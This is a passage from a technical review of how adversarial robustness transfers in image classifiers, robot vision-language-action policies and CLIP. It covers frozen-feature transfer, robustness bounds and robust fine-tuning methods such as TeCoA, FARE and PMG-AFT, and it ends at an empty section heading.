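Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, began by looking for the part of a network that makes it robust. They took two adversarially trained networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100, and divided each into 17 blocks of layers. They reset the last block, retrained it on clean images and measured robust accuracy. Then they did the same with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on. Retraining only the final layers slightly increased robust accuracy, but as they retrained more blocks, it suddenly dropped. They concluded that the robustness lies mainly in the features that earlier layers pass to the final ones.

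If so, the same features might also make a network robust on a different task. To test this, they replaced the last layer, froze the others, and trained the new layer on clean images from the target task. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Source task | Target task | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 41.59% | 11.63% |
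| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 50 classes | 58.48% | 15.86% |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | The same 50 classes | 64.96% | 25.16% |

When the source network had ordinary training, robust accuracy was 0.00% in all four cases, although clean accuracy was higher (83.05% in the first row). Some robustness therefore carries over to a task with no adversarial training of its own. The amount is modest, since 17.70% is much closer to the 10% scored by a classifier that always gives the same answer than to the 45.84% from adversarial training directly on CIFAR-10. The last two rows isolate the effect of new classes, because the images are otherwise the same. New classes lowered robust accuracy by about nine points.

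Shafahi and colleagues average the last two rows to get 61.72% clean and 20.51% robust accuracy. They compare this with 59.87% and 22.76% for a network adversarially trained on all of CIFAR-100. The comparison favours transfer because each half-classifier chooses among 50 classes rather than 100, and one of the two had already been adversarially trained on its own classes.

A larger source task gave better clean accuracy. With a new last layer, an ImageNet network that had about 27% robust accuracy at 5/255 reached 88.33% clean and 22.66% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 68.88% clean and 15.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Networks of the same architecture adversarially trained on the CIFAR images were far more robust, at 53.11% on CIFAR-10 and 29.54% on CIFAR-100, but less accurate on clean images.

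CIFAR has tens of thousands of labelled images for such training, but the biologist has only 25. Shafahi and colleagues repeated the comparison with fewer training images per class. With very few images, training a new last layer on clean images worked better than fine-tuning on attacked images, both with and without an attack. With more images, fine-tuning made the network more robust, but it took about three times the computation and gave lower accuracy on clean images.

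They also checked for gradient masking. Putting five hidden layers instead of one linear layer on top of an ordinary ImageNet network raised its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD from 0.00% to 6.61%, without any adversarial training. They suspected that the network had fitted its training images so perfectly that the gradients vanished. An attack with a loss that does not flatten out in this way brought the accuracy back to 0.00%. The same attack did not break the classifiers built on robust features.

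### Retraining the whole network

Freezing the features limits clean accuracy because the network cannot learn features that only the new task needs. When Shafahi and colleagues instead retrained all layers almost without restriction, moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose to 89.07% but robust accuracy fell to 0.61%.

They treated this as a case of forgetting and borrowed a remedy from lifelong learning, the study of networks that learn tasks one after another. The remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

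$$\min_{w,\,\theta}\; L\big(w,\, z_\theta(x),\, y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|z_\theta(x)-z_{\theta^*}(x)\big\|_2$$

Here z_θ(x) stands for the features of image x under the current weights θ, θ* for the original robust weights, and w for the new last layer. The network can change freely when λ = 0, while a very large λ in effect freezes the features. The developer computes the original features of each training image once and stores them, so the penalty adds little computation. Training does not require adversarial attacks.

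| λ | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Frozen features | 72.05% | 17.70% |

At λ = 0.005 the network gains seven points of clean accuracy over frozen features and loses almost no robustness. Only the frozen network trained on randomly altered copies of the images, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference. On the split version of CIFAR-100, λ = 0.01 gained about five points with almost no loss of robustness. Cutting λ from 0.005 to 0.001 removes most of the robustness, so a developer would have to attack the target model at several values of λ to choose one, even though training uses only clean images.

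It is not obvious why this works. The penalty compares the two sets of features only on clean images, and a network could match the original on all of them while reacting quite differently to perturbed ones. Presumably the easiest way to keep the penalty low during training is to stay near the original weights, which also preserves robustness, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

Later experiments complicate the advice to freeze. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of adapting two robust networks on clean images: training a new last layer, fine-tuning the whole network, and training a new last layer before fine-tuning the whole network. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

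| Source and target | New last layer | Whole network | Last layer, then whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% | 89.2% / 27.1% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% | 98.5% / 44.5% |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 95.6% / 73.9% |
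| ImageNet to Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% | 93.9% / 85.9% |

The two source networks differ in more than their training images, so the figures are safer to compare along a row than down a column. Full fine-tuning removed most of the CIFAR-100 network's robustness, as Shafahi's group had found, but with the ImageNet network it increased robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, frozen features gave no robustness, while fine-tuning on clean images raised robust accuracy to 63.5%.

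Nern and colleagues attribute the failure of the frozen features to the difference between the target and source images. CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images are only 32 and 28 pixels wide, and after enlargement to ImageNet's format they look very unlike the photographs used to make the network robust. Fine-tuning lets the features adjust to the enlarged images. Freezing is therefore a sensible default only when the target images resemble the source images.

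### Robust fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

Shafahi's group hoped to spare developers adversarial training on the target task, but this has not worked for developers who want high robustness and have enough data. According to *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), high robustness still requires adversarial training during fine-tuning, which can take up to ten times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

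The same paper found that one-step FGSM training, which often collapses when a network learns from scratch, is much more stable in fine-tuning. It took a quarter of the time of PGD training, and its robust accuracy was on average only 0.39 points lower at a budget of 4 pixel levels and 1.39 points lower at 8. When only the last layer was trainable, FGSM stayed stable up to 32 levels. A likely reason is that catastrophic overfitting requires the loss surface to curve sharply around the training images, and a single linear layer on fixed features has limited ability to produce that curvature.

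Robust pretrained networks are also scarce. As Nern and colleagues point out, developers of the largest pretrained models have not adopted adversarial training, probably because of the computation it requires. Many users will therefore have to start robust fine-tuning from a non-robust network. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that this often works badly even at small perturbation budgets, and that some models end up close to random guessing. Training under attack delays learning of the new task until late in training, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning it begins immediately. The paper proposes varying ε on a schedule during training instead of holding it fixed.

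Some researchers instead try to tune a network once and then use it for many tasks. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) cite an earlier method that raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. Their own system combines two adversarially tuned public encoders (the parts of a network that turn an input into features) with a third trained only on clean images, and chooses between them based on the confidence of each one's classifier. They report gains of up to 29.20 points in clean accuracy and 73.86 points in robust accuracy.

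Training the third encoder on the developer's own images could by itself explain much of the gain in clean accuracy. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy rose from 66.41% to 94.59% on photographs of house numbers, but it did not rise on STL10, whose pictures are much more like CIFAR-10's. The robustness figure assumes an attacker who computes perturbations on the public encoder and never sees the finished model. This threat is realistic because anyone can download the encoder, but it is a transferred attack, and an attacker with access to all three branches could target them together.

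### Good transfer of clean accuracy is a separate matter

Robust networks are also reputed to be good starting points for tasks that don't involve attacks. This reputation rests largely on *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* by Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), who adapted robust and ordinary ImageNet networks to 12 classification tasks, including aircraft models, pet breeds, food and textures. With frozen features, the robust networks had higher average accuracy on all 12 tasks, by 0.06 points on textures to 21.08 points on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning the whole network shrank the differences to between −0.19 and +3.02 points.

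These are all clean accuracies. The result is surprising because the robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet, and higher ImageNet accuracy usually means better transfer. Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness each improve transfer separately. When they held robustness fixed, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better.

It also disagrees with Shafahi's results, where the ordinary ImageNet network had higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (90.49% against 88.33%). One difference is that Salman and colleagues searched for the best network and training budget for each task, whereas Shafahi's group used one network with one budget.

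The budgets they chose show that this finding has little to do with attacks. The best ε, measured in the ℓ2 norm, was 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, and roughly ten times smaller for the other ten tasks. An ℓ2 budget of 0.3, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by about a fifth of one pixel level. A network trained against such changes may well have useful features, but its training has hardly prepared it for an attack of 8 levels.

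Salman and colleagues attribute the variation to how fine the detail in each task is. A network trained to ignore every change of size ε must also ignore real differences between classes that are no larger. Enlarging a CIFAR image spreads each pixel over many, which makes the differences between classes larger and allows a larger ε. To test this explanation, they shrank the images of all 12 datasets to CIFAR's size before enlarging them again. The curves of accuracy against ε, which had differed from task to task, then nearly coincided.

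Some theory also supports the clean result. *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* (2021) proves that, for linear features, adversarial training on many varied source tasks can learn a better shared representation and so lower the error on the target task, even when the source classifiers perform poorly. In the proof, the gain comes from the easy tasks, on which adversarial training concentrates.

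None of this implies that the target model will resist an attack. The CIFAR-100 network that Nern's group fine-tuned for CIFAR-10 had 94.2% clean accuracy but only 3.9% robust accuracy, so clean accuracy alone would have made the transfer look successful.

The clean advantage may also depend on training on the target images. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained classifiers on several domains, or styles and sources of image, and tested them on a further domain with the same classes and no fine-tuning. They used a budget of 2/255 and the standard AutoAttack tests. These are the results of PGD training on four collections:

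| | Clean, training domains | Robust, training domains | Clean, new domain | Robust, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.83% | 76.00% | 75.29% | 56.69% |
| VLCS | 79.70% | 58.76% | 69.15% | 47.12% |
| OfficeHome | 72.04% | 52.32% | 52.19% | 34.03% |
| TerraIncognita | 71.62% | 52.85% | 27.53% | 3.96% |

Ordinary training gave higher clean accuracy on the new domain in every collection, for example 80.24% on PACS. Robustness carried over fairly well in the first three. On PACS, robust accuracy in the new domain was 75% of clean accuracy, compared with 82% in the training domains. On TerraIncognita the same ratio fell from 74% to 14%, so the model recognising fewer animals in clean images does not fully explain the collapse in robust accuracy.

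TerraIncognita, the collection closest to the biologist's problem, contains pictures of wild animals taken by automatic cameras, and each domain is a different location. A developer could not easily have foreseen the failure by comparing images. Alhamoud and colleagues found that a standard measure of visual similarity between domains poorly predicted how much robustness carried over.

### Bounding a classifier by its features

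When the features are frozen and the last layer is linear, a short argument connects the robustness of the two. Write the class scores as f(x) = Wg(x), where g(x) is the feature vector and W has one row of weights per class. A perturbation δ moves the features by g(x + δ) − g(x). The lead of class y over class j then changes by the product of that movement with the difference between the two classes' rows of weights, w_y − w_j. This product is at most the length of one times the length of the other. If M is the longest movement that the budget allows, the answer y cannot change as long as every other class j satisfies

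$$M\,\|w_y-w_j\|_2\;<\;s_y-s_j$$

where s_y and s_j are the scores of the two classes on the unaltered image.

Suppose the biologist's classifier scores a photograph 3.0 for fox and 1.0 for badger, the closest competing class, and the rows of weights for these two classes are 4 apart. Any movement of the features shorter than 0.5 then leaves the prediction unchanged.

Nern and colleagues prove this criterion along with a version for the average loss. Let S be the largest movement of the features that an attacker can cause, averaged over n images. They call S the adversarial sensitivity score. With probability at least 1 − ρ,

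$$L_{\text{adv}}-L_{\text{clean}}\;\le\;C_1\,\|W\|\,S\;+\;C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

C₁ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and C₂ is the largest value the loss can take. For the usual classification loss, C₁ is 2 and ‖W‖ is the length of the longest row of W.

The theorem makes only weak assumptions. The last layer must be linear, the loss must be bounded and must not change too abruptly, and the n images must be drawn independently and not used to train the classifier. The theorem holds however the features and the last layer were trained, so the number of source tasks and the amount of source data do not appear in the bound. The n images are used only to estimate S, and quadrupling their number halves the error of that estimate. The theorem does not guarantee that S will be small on a new task, so S has to be measured on that task.

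In practice, the average bound is too loose to give a useful guarantee. For the CIFAR-100 network with a new last layer for CIFAR-10, S was 0.98 and the longest row of W had length 4.4, so the bound allows the loss to rise by 2 × 4.4 × 0.98, or about 8.6. The actual rise was 0.74. A classifier that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of 2.3, so the bound does not rule out results worse than guessing. The bound is also loose where transfer worked best. For the ImageNet network on Intel Image, it allows a rise of 7.7, and the measured rise was 0.14.

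The criterion for single images does better. On Intel Image, 56.2% of test images satisfied it and 85.3% withstood the attack. With the CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10, the figures were 13.4% and 42.2%, but with the ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 they were 0.1% and 16%. Every image that satisfied the criterion withstood the attack. However, satisfying the criterion does not certify robustness, because the search for the largest movement of the features may have missed a worse perturbation.

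The score is useful as a warning. It needs no labels, so a developer can compute it before fitting anything. The ImageNet network had a score of 1.27 on ImageNet. With a new last layer, its robust accuracy was 85.3% on Intel Image (score 2.75), 16% on CIFAR-10 (score 15.7) and 0% on Fashion-MNIST (score 53.2). The biologist could run the same check on a folder of unlabelled photographs, and a score many times higher than on the source images would be a reason not to rely on frozen features. The score did not predict how robust a network would be after full fine-tuning, which changes the features and therefore the score.

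The bound also gives a reason to keep the last layer's weights small. Using the CIFAR-100 network, Nern and colleagues found that attacks on CIFAR-10 raised the loss by 0.46 when they penalised large weights, compared with 0.74 without the penalty.

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) explains why adversarial pretraining should produce stable features, using a simple model in which every input is a mixture of a few basic patterns. Ordinary pretraining can produce a network whose neurons each respond to several patterns at once, and a last layer fitted to it on clean data is not robust. If adversarial pretraining produces neurons that each respond to a single pattern, the last layer inherits the network's robustness, provided the target task is built from the same patterns as the source task.

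### How the number of source tasks enters

*Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* (Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound that depends on the number of tasks, for a training procedure with two stages. The first stage uses adversarial training on t source tasks, with n examples each, to fit one shared representation and a separate simple predictor for each task. The second stage keeps the representation fixed and uses adversarial training to fit a new predictor to m examples of the target task.

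The theorem limits the excess adversarial risk, which is the expected loss under attack minus the lowest such loss that any predictor of the permitted kind could reach on the target task. Apart from constants and logarithms, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{d\,C_F}{n}+\frac{d\,C_H}{nt}}\;+\;\sqrt{\frac{k\,C_F}{m}}\;+\;\eta$$

An input has d values and a representation has k. C_H measures the complexity of the permitted representations, which is very large for deep networks, and C_F measures that of the predictors, which is small for linear ones. Pooling tasks helps because C_H, the harder part of the learning, is divided by nt, the total number of source examples. The new task only has to learn its own small predictor, whose complexity appears in the term with m.

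Adding source tasks helps only up to a point. A separate predictor must be learned for each source task from n examples, so the term d·C_F/n does not shrink as t grows. To bring the whole bound towards zero, the developer needs more examples of both the target task and each source task.

The numbers ν and η describe how well the source tasks cover the target task. Every representation's shortfall on the target task must be at most 1/ν times its average shortfall on the source tasks, plus η. If a feature matters for the target task but for none of the source tasks, a representation can lack it and still look perfect during the first stage. Then ν is tiny or η is large, and the bound is useless. Nobody has a practical way to measure either number for real image tasks.

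Watkins and colleagues also assume that all tasks, including the target, draw their inputs from the same distribution and differ only in the labels, which rules out most of the experiments described so far. A single archive of animal photographs labelled by species, by age and by time of day would qualify. The tasks made from mini-ImageNet do not, because the test classes never appear among the training images. The theorem also requires that both stages find the true minimum of the adversarial loss, that the functions involved do not change too abruptly, and that an attack cannot produce an input outside the original domain.

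Even where the assumptions hold, realistic numbers make the bound uninformative. Suppose images have d = 21,168 values, the representation has k = 512 features, and C_F, ν and all the constants equal 1, which is generous. The first square root is then at least 2.7 with 3,000 images per source task, and the second is about 4.5 with the biologist's 25 photographs. If the loss runs from 0 to 1, a bound above 1 excludes nothing. The second term alone would need more than 512 labelled examples to fall below 1.

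The rate improves if some permitted predictor has zero adversarial loss on every task. For smooth losses, the square roots then disappear, so four times as much data cuts the bound to a quarter instead of a half. Published robust accuracies on natural images give little reason to think that today's networks are close to zero adversarial loss.

The bound depends on the perturbation budget only through a logarithm, even though robust accuracy falls sharply between 2/255 and 8/255. These facts are compatible because the bound covers only the excess risk, meaning the loss above the best achievable, and a larger budget also raises the best achievable loss. A model could therefore have a small excess risk and still misclassify most attacked images.

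Watkins and colleagues' bound assumes adversarial training on the target task, as in the robust fine-tuning of 2025. Nern and colleagues' bound also covers a last layer trained on clean images. Kumano proves a different kind of guarantee, for transformers that adapt by reading a prompt.

### Adding one robot's defence to another

In all the work above, the target model is built on top of the robust one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, instead tried to transfer robustness into an existing model. Their models are vision-language-action policies, which control a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. They used the LIBERO simulator, which has four suites of ten tasks each (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), with a separate policy fine-tuned for each suite from the same starting network.

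The method is a subtraction and an addition. Zhang and colleagues ran adversarial fine-tuning on the visual encoder of the Spatial policy and recorded how much every weight changed:

$$\Delta_{\text{Spatial}}=\theta^{\text{robust}}_{\text{Spatial}}-\theta_{\text{Spatial}}$$

They then added Δ to the visual encoder's weights in both the Goal and Long policies, neither of which had been adversarially trained. Adding Δ can work only if the encoders have the same architecture and started from the same initial weights, since otherwise a given weight would play a different role in each.

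They also computed a change for the Object suite and combined it with the Spatial change. A plain average of the two was worse than the Spatial change alone. The two changes point in nearly unrelated directions (cosine similarity 0.09), so their average is shorter, with a length of 7.8 compared with a mean of 10.6 for the originals. Multiplying the average by 1.35 restores the length and keeps the direction.

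Each figure in the table is the percentage of 500 episodes that succeeded with an adversarial patch in view of both cameras. "Fixed" patches were computed against the original, undefended policy. For the "re-optimised" columns, Zhang and colleagues computed new patches against each defended policy.

| Defence | Goal, fixed | Goal, re-optimised | Long, fixed | Long, re-optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
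| None | 22.2 | 22.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Spatial change | 87.2 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 34.6 |
| Average of two changes | 76.6 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 28.6 |
| Rescaled average | 95.4 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 46.6 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning on the target suite | 96.2 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 43.8 |

Without patches, the rescaled average left success on Goal at 97.2% and lowered it on Long from 93.2% to 92.4%.

The re-optimised columns are the better test of the defence, because the other patches were made for the undefended policy and only transferred to the defended one. The defence still helps a lot against re-optimised patches, but the defended robot fails more than half the time on the Long suite. The true success rates may be even lower, because the researchers optimised each camera's patch separately, and a pair designed together could do more damage. On Long, the borrowed defence scores 2.8 points higher than adversarial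 fine-tuning on that suite, but with 500 episodes per figure the gap could easily be chance, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim superiority.

The added change needs to be about the right length. Adding the two changes in full, which doubles the average, cut success under fixed patches to 74.2% on Goal and 54.4% on Long, and also lowered success without patches.

Patches are a different threat from the norm-bounded perturbations studied in the rest of the literature on robustness transfer. A patch is visible and covers a small part of the view, where it can change the pixels by any amount, whereas a norm-bounded perturbation can change the whole image, but only slightly. The results are therefore no evidence that a defence against small perturbations could be copied in the same way. Patches may even be an easy case. If adversarial fine-tuning mainly trains the encoder to ignore a conspicuous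 printed square, that would help equally in every task with the same cameras.

The protection is also specific to the attack that the source policies trained against. On OpenVLA, an earlier policy, changes learned from one type of patch raised success on Goal under that patch from 0% to 59.2%. Under a second type, which disrupts the model's attention, success reached only 2.0%. Changes from another defence method gave 72.4% and 71.8% success under the two patch types, respectively. In each case, the target policy resisted much the same attacks as a policy trained directly with the defence.

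Trials with a physical robot arm and printed patches gave smaller gains. Over four tasks with 100 attempts each, the patches cut average success from 68.0% to 20.3%. The rescaled average of changes from two other tasks raised it to 45.8%, close to the 48.5% from adversarial fine-tuning on the task itself. A change from a single other task raised it only to 27.5%, whereas in simulation such a change had raised success on Goal from 22.2% to 87.2%.

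## Vision-language models tested on unseen classification tasks

The biologist needed 25 labelled photographs to adapt a few-shot learner or to fit a new last layer. CLIP, which matches images with text, needs only the names of the five species. Researchers can therefore fine-tune CLIP to resist attacks on one dataset, then measure how well that robustness transfers to a dozen others without further training.

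### Classifying by name

CLIP consists of two networks that OpenAI trained together on 400 million captioned images. The image encoder φ turns a picture into a vector called its embedding. The text encoder ψ turns a sentence into a vector with the same number of entries. Training moved each image's embedding towards its own caption's embedding and away from those of other captions.

To set up a classifier, the user writes one sentence t_k for each class, such as "a photo of a fox". CLIP scores a picture x against each sentence by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings and outputs the class with the highest score:

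$$s_k(x)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big),\qquad \hat y=\arg\max_k\, s_k(x)$$

To get probabilities, CLIP divides the scores by a small temperature τ before comparing them. With τ = 0.01, a score of 0.30 for fox and 0.27 for badger makes fox about 20 (e³) times as probable, so small differences in angle decide the answer.

In the general objective, the list of class names replaces the support set, and adaptation means running the names through the text encoder to produce the vectors that serve as the last layer. A new list defines a new task without changing any weights, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

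All these tasks use the same image encoder, so its weakness affects them all. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested a large version of CLIP on 13 datasets, including car models, flowers and satellite images. Average accuracy was 73.1% on clean images and 0.0% under attack at a budget of 2/255. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller version on 14 datasets, and accuracy fell from 62.03% to 0.05% at a smaller budget of 1/255.

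Xing and colleagues also found that attacks on 256 ImageNet pictures rotated their embeddings by an average of 0.59 radians, or about 34 degrees. A rotation that large changes a picture's similarity to sentences of all kinds, not only to the class names the attacker used. An attacker can also work without class names, by searching for the perturbation that moves the embedding as far as possible from its original position.

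### TeCoA: training against a fixed list of names

Suppose a developer gave CLIP a new last layer for ImageNet and ran ordinary adversarial training. The image embeddings could move anywhere as long as the new layer moved with them, and they might then no longer match sentences about other classes. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, avoid this by using text vectors as the last layer during training as well. Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), works as follows:

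1. Run the 1,000 ImageNet class names through the text encoder, which stays frozen.
2. Draw a batch of labelled ImageNet pictures, and use PGD to find the perturbation of each that most lowers the probability of the correct name.
3. Update the image encoder to raise that probability on the attacked pictures.

The loss for a picture x with label y is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(\phi;x,y)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{s_y(x+\delta)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k(x+\delta)/\tau}}$$

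Mao and colleagues report an average gain of 31 points in robust accuracy across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They also tried tuning a visual prompt instead of the weights. Fine-tuning the weights worked better than prompt tuning when the loss included text, but worse when it didn't.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two ways in which this loss ties the encoder to the training task. The loss depends only on the K training names, so training can distort an image's similarity to any other sentence without increasing the loss. Training can also change each embedding's length arbitrarily, because the cosine does not depend on length. Other systems built on CLIP do depend on it, although zero-shot classification does not.

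### FARE: staying close to the original embedding

The method that Schlarmann and colleagues propose instead, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy φ₀ of the original image encoder and trains φ so that even the worst attacked version of a picture has an embedding close to the original one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi;x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

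PGD again approximates the maximum. Since δ = 0 is a permitted perturbation, a low loss also means that the embedding of the clean image has hardly changed.

A small distance protects every possible list of names at once. Schlarmann and colleagues prove an inequality for clean pictures, and the same argument covers attacked ones. For any sentence t,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}$$

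Suppose the original embedding has length 10 and no attack can move it by more than 0.1. Then no similarity changes by more than 0.02. If "fox" leads "badger" by more than 0.04 before an attack, it still leads afterwards, although neither word appeared in training.

FARE still depends on its training images, because the distance it minimises between clean and attacked embeddings isn't guaranteed to stay small on images unlike them. It also preserves the original model's mistakes. If CLIP mistakes a badger for a skunk, FARE trains the encoder to make the same mistake under attack.

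Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned the large CLIP model with both methods on ImageNet, at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Two passes through the data took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. The table gives average accuracy on the 13 other datasets under the first two attacks in AutoAttack, the standard set of tests.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
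|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

At equal training budgets, FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA. TeCoA does better on ImageNet itself, as expected, because it trains on the labels. At 2/255, TeCoA had 80.2% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.9% for the original CLIP, but it lost 13 points on the other datasets.

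FARE's half-point lead in the bottom right of the table comes from one dataset, PCAM, whose two classes are tissue with and without tumour. On clean PCAM images, the original CLIP is barely better than chance. FARE at 4/255 scored about 50% with and without attacks, as would a model that always gave the same answer. TeCoA scored 44.0% under attack. Without PCAM, the averages at 4/255 are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA.

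### PMG-AFT: labels and the original model together

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, combine the two ideas. Their method, PMG-AFT, keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two penalties. Let x′ be the attacked picture, p the current model's probabilities over the training names, and p₀ those of the original model:

$$L=L_{\text{TeCoA}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p_0(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

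KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and both weights are 1. The first penalty keeps the model's output close to the original model's, and the second keeps its output on attacked pictures close to its output on clean ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small CLIP on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and averaged their results over that dataset and 15 others at 1/255.

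| Loss | Clean | Robust, 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| With the first penalty | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| With both penalties | 55.72% | 32.04% |

The first penalty mostly restores clean accuracy. The second adds robustness and takes back some of that gain.

The robust figures are probably too high, because the undefended CLIP still scored 17.38% under this attack, when it ought to score near zero. On CIFAR-10 it scored 42.18%, but only 0.77% when Xing and colleagues tested it with ten-step PGD at the same budget. Under AutoAttack, the averages fell to 1.74% for the undefended model, 10.33% for TeCoA and 17.91% for PMG-AFT. PMG-AFT still leads, but its robust accuracy is little more than half its PGD figure. Looking at the score of an undefended CLIP is a quick way to check any such test.

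Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried matching features instead of probabilities, but this did worse than TeCoA alone, with 38.32% clean and 22.90% robust accuracy. FARE matches features successfully, perhaps because its target is the original model's embedding of the clean picture. PMG-AFT's first penalty instead uses the original model's response to the attacked picture, and that response may be wrong.

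### What the usual test measures

Most later work fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet alone and tests it on about 14 to 16 other datasets. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) describes two common settings: two steps of PGD at 1/255, following TeCoA, and ten steps at 2/255, following FARE. The choice affects the baselines' results. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), TeCoA does better with ten attack steps and a different optimiser than with its original settings.

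The few-shot learners trained on thousands of sampled tasks, but training here uses a single task with 1,000 classes. Any robustness on other tasks has to come from the breadth of that task and from what CLIP had already learned.

"Unseen" means that the model had no adversarial training on the test dataset, but the classes may still be familiar. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include foxes and badgers, so they could include the biologist's species. STL10, a common test set of everyday objects, takes its pictures from ImageNet, and ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch show ImageNet classes in other styles.

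### Results from 2025 and 2026

Two sets of tests from 2026 compare many methods under equal conditions on the small CLIP model ViT-B/32. Xing and colleagues ran one, and Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) reported the other in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. In both, the training budget equals the test budget and the averages leave out ImageNet.

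| Model, attack and datasets | Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, AutoAttack at 1/255, 14 datasets (Xing and colleagues) | No fine-tuning | 62.0% | 0.1% |
| | TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| | FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| | PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| | AdvFLYP | 55.8% | 37.7% |
| ViT-B/32, ℓ∞ attack at 2/255, 15 datasets (Cui and colleagues) | No fine-tuning | 65.9% | 0.4% |
| | TeCoA | 48.8% | 26.5% |
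| | FARE | 57.1% | 29.7% |
| | PMG-AFT | 53.6% | 32.0% |
| | QT-AFT | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| | AGFT | 56.1% | 33.7% |
| | TRAG | 58.8% | 34.7% |

Figures are comparable only within the same block, because the two groups' tests give different results for the same method even at equal budgets. Cui and colleagues also tested TeCoA at 1/255, where it averaged 38.4% over their datasets including ImageNet, six points more than in the other test. FARE is eleven points behind TeCoA in the first block and three points ahead in the second. In the first block, FARE's clean accuracy is only 2.6 points below the original model's, so training at 1/255 with two attack steps apparently changed the encoder very little.

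Results for TGA-ZSR, a method that guides the model's attention with text, show that weaker attacks can overstate robustness. In tests by Xing and colleagues, it scored 37.93% under ten-step PGD, better than PMG-AFT, but 0.07% under AutoAttack, which suggests gradient masking. Cui and colleagues report 28.7% for the same method at twice the budget, so either their attack was weaker than AutoAttack or the two groups' versions of TGA-ZSR differ greatly.

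### Captions instead of class names

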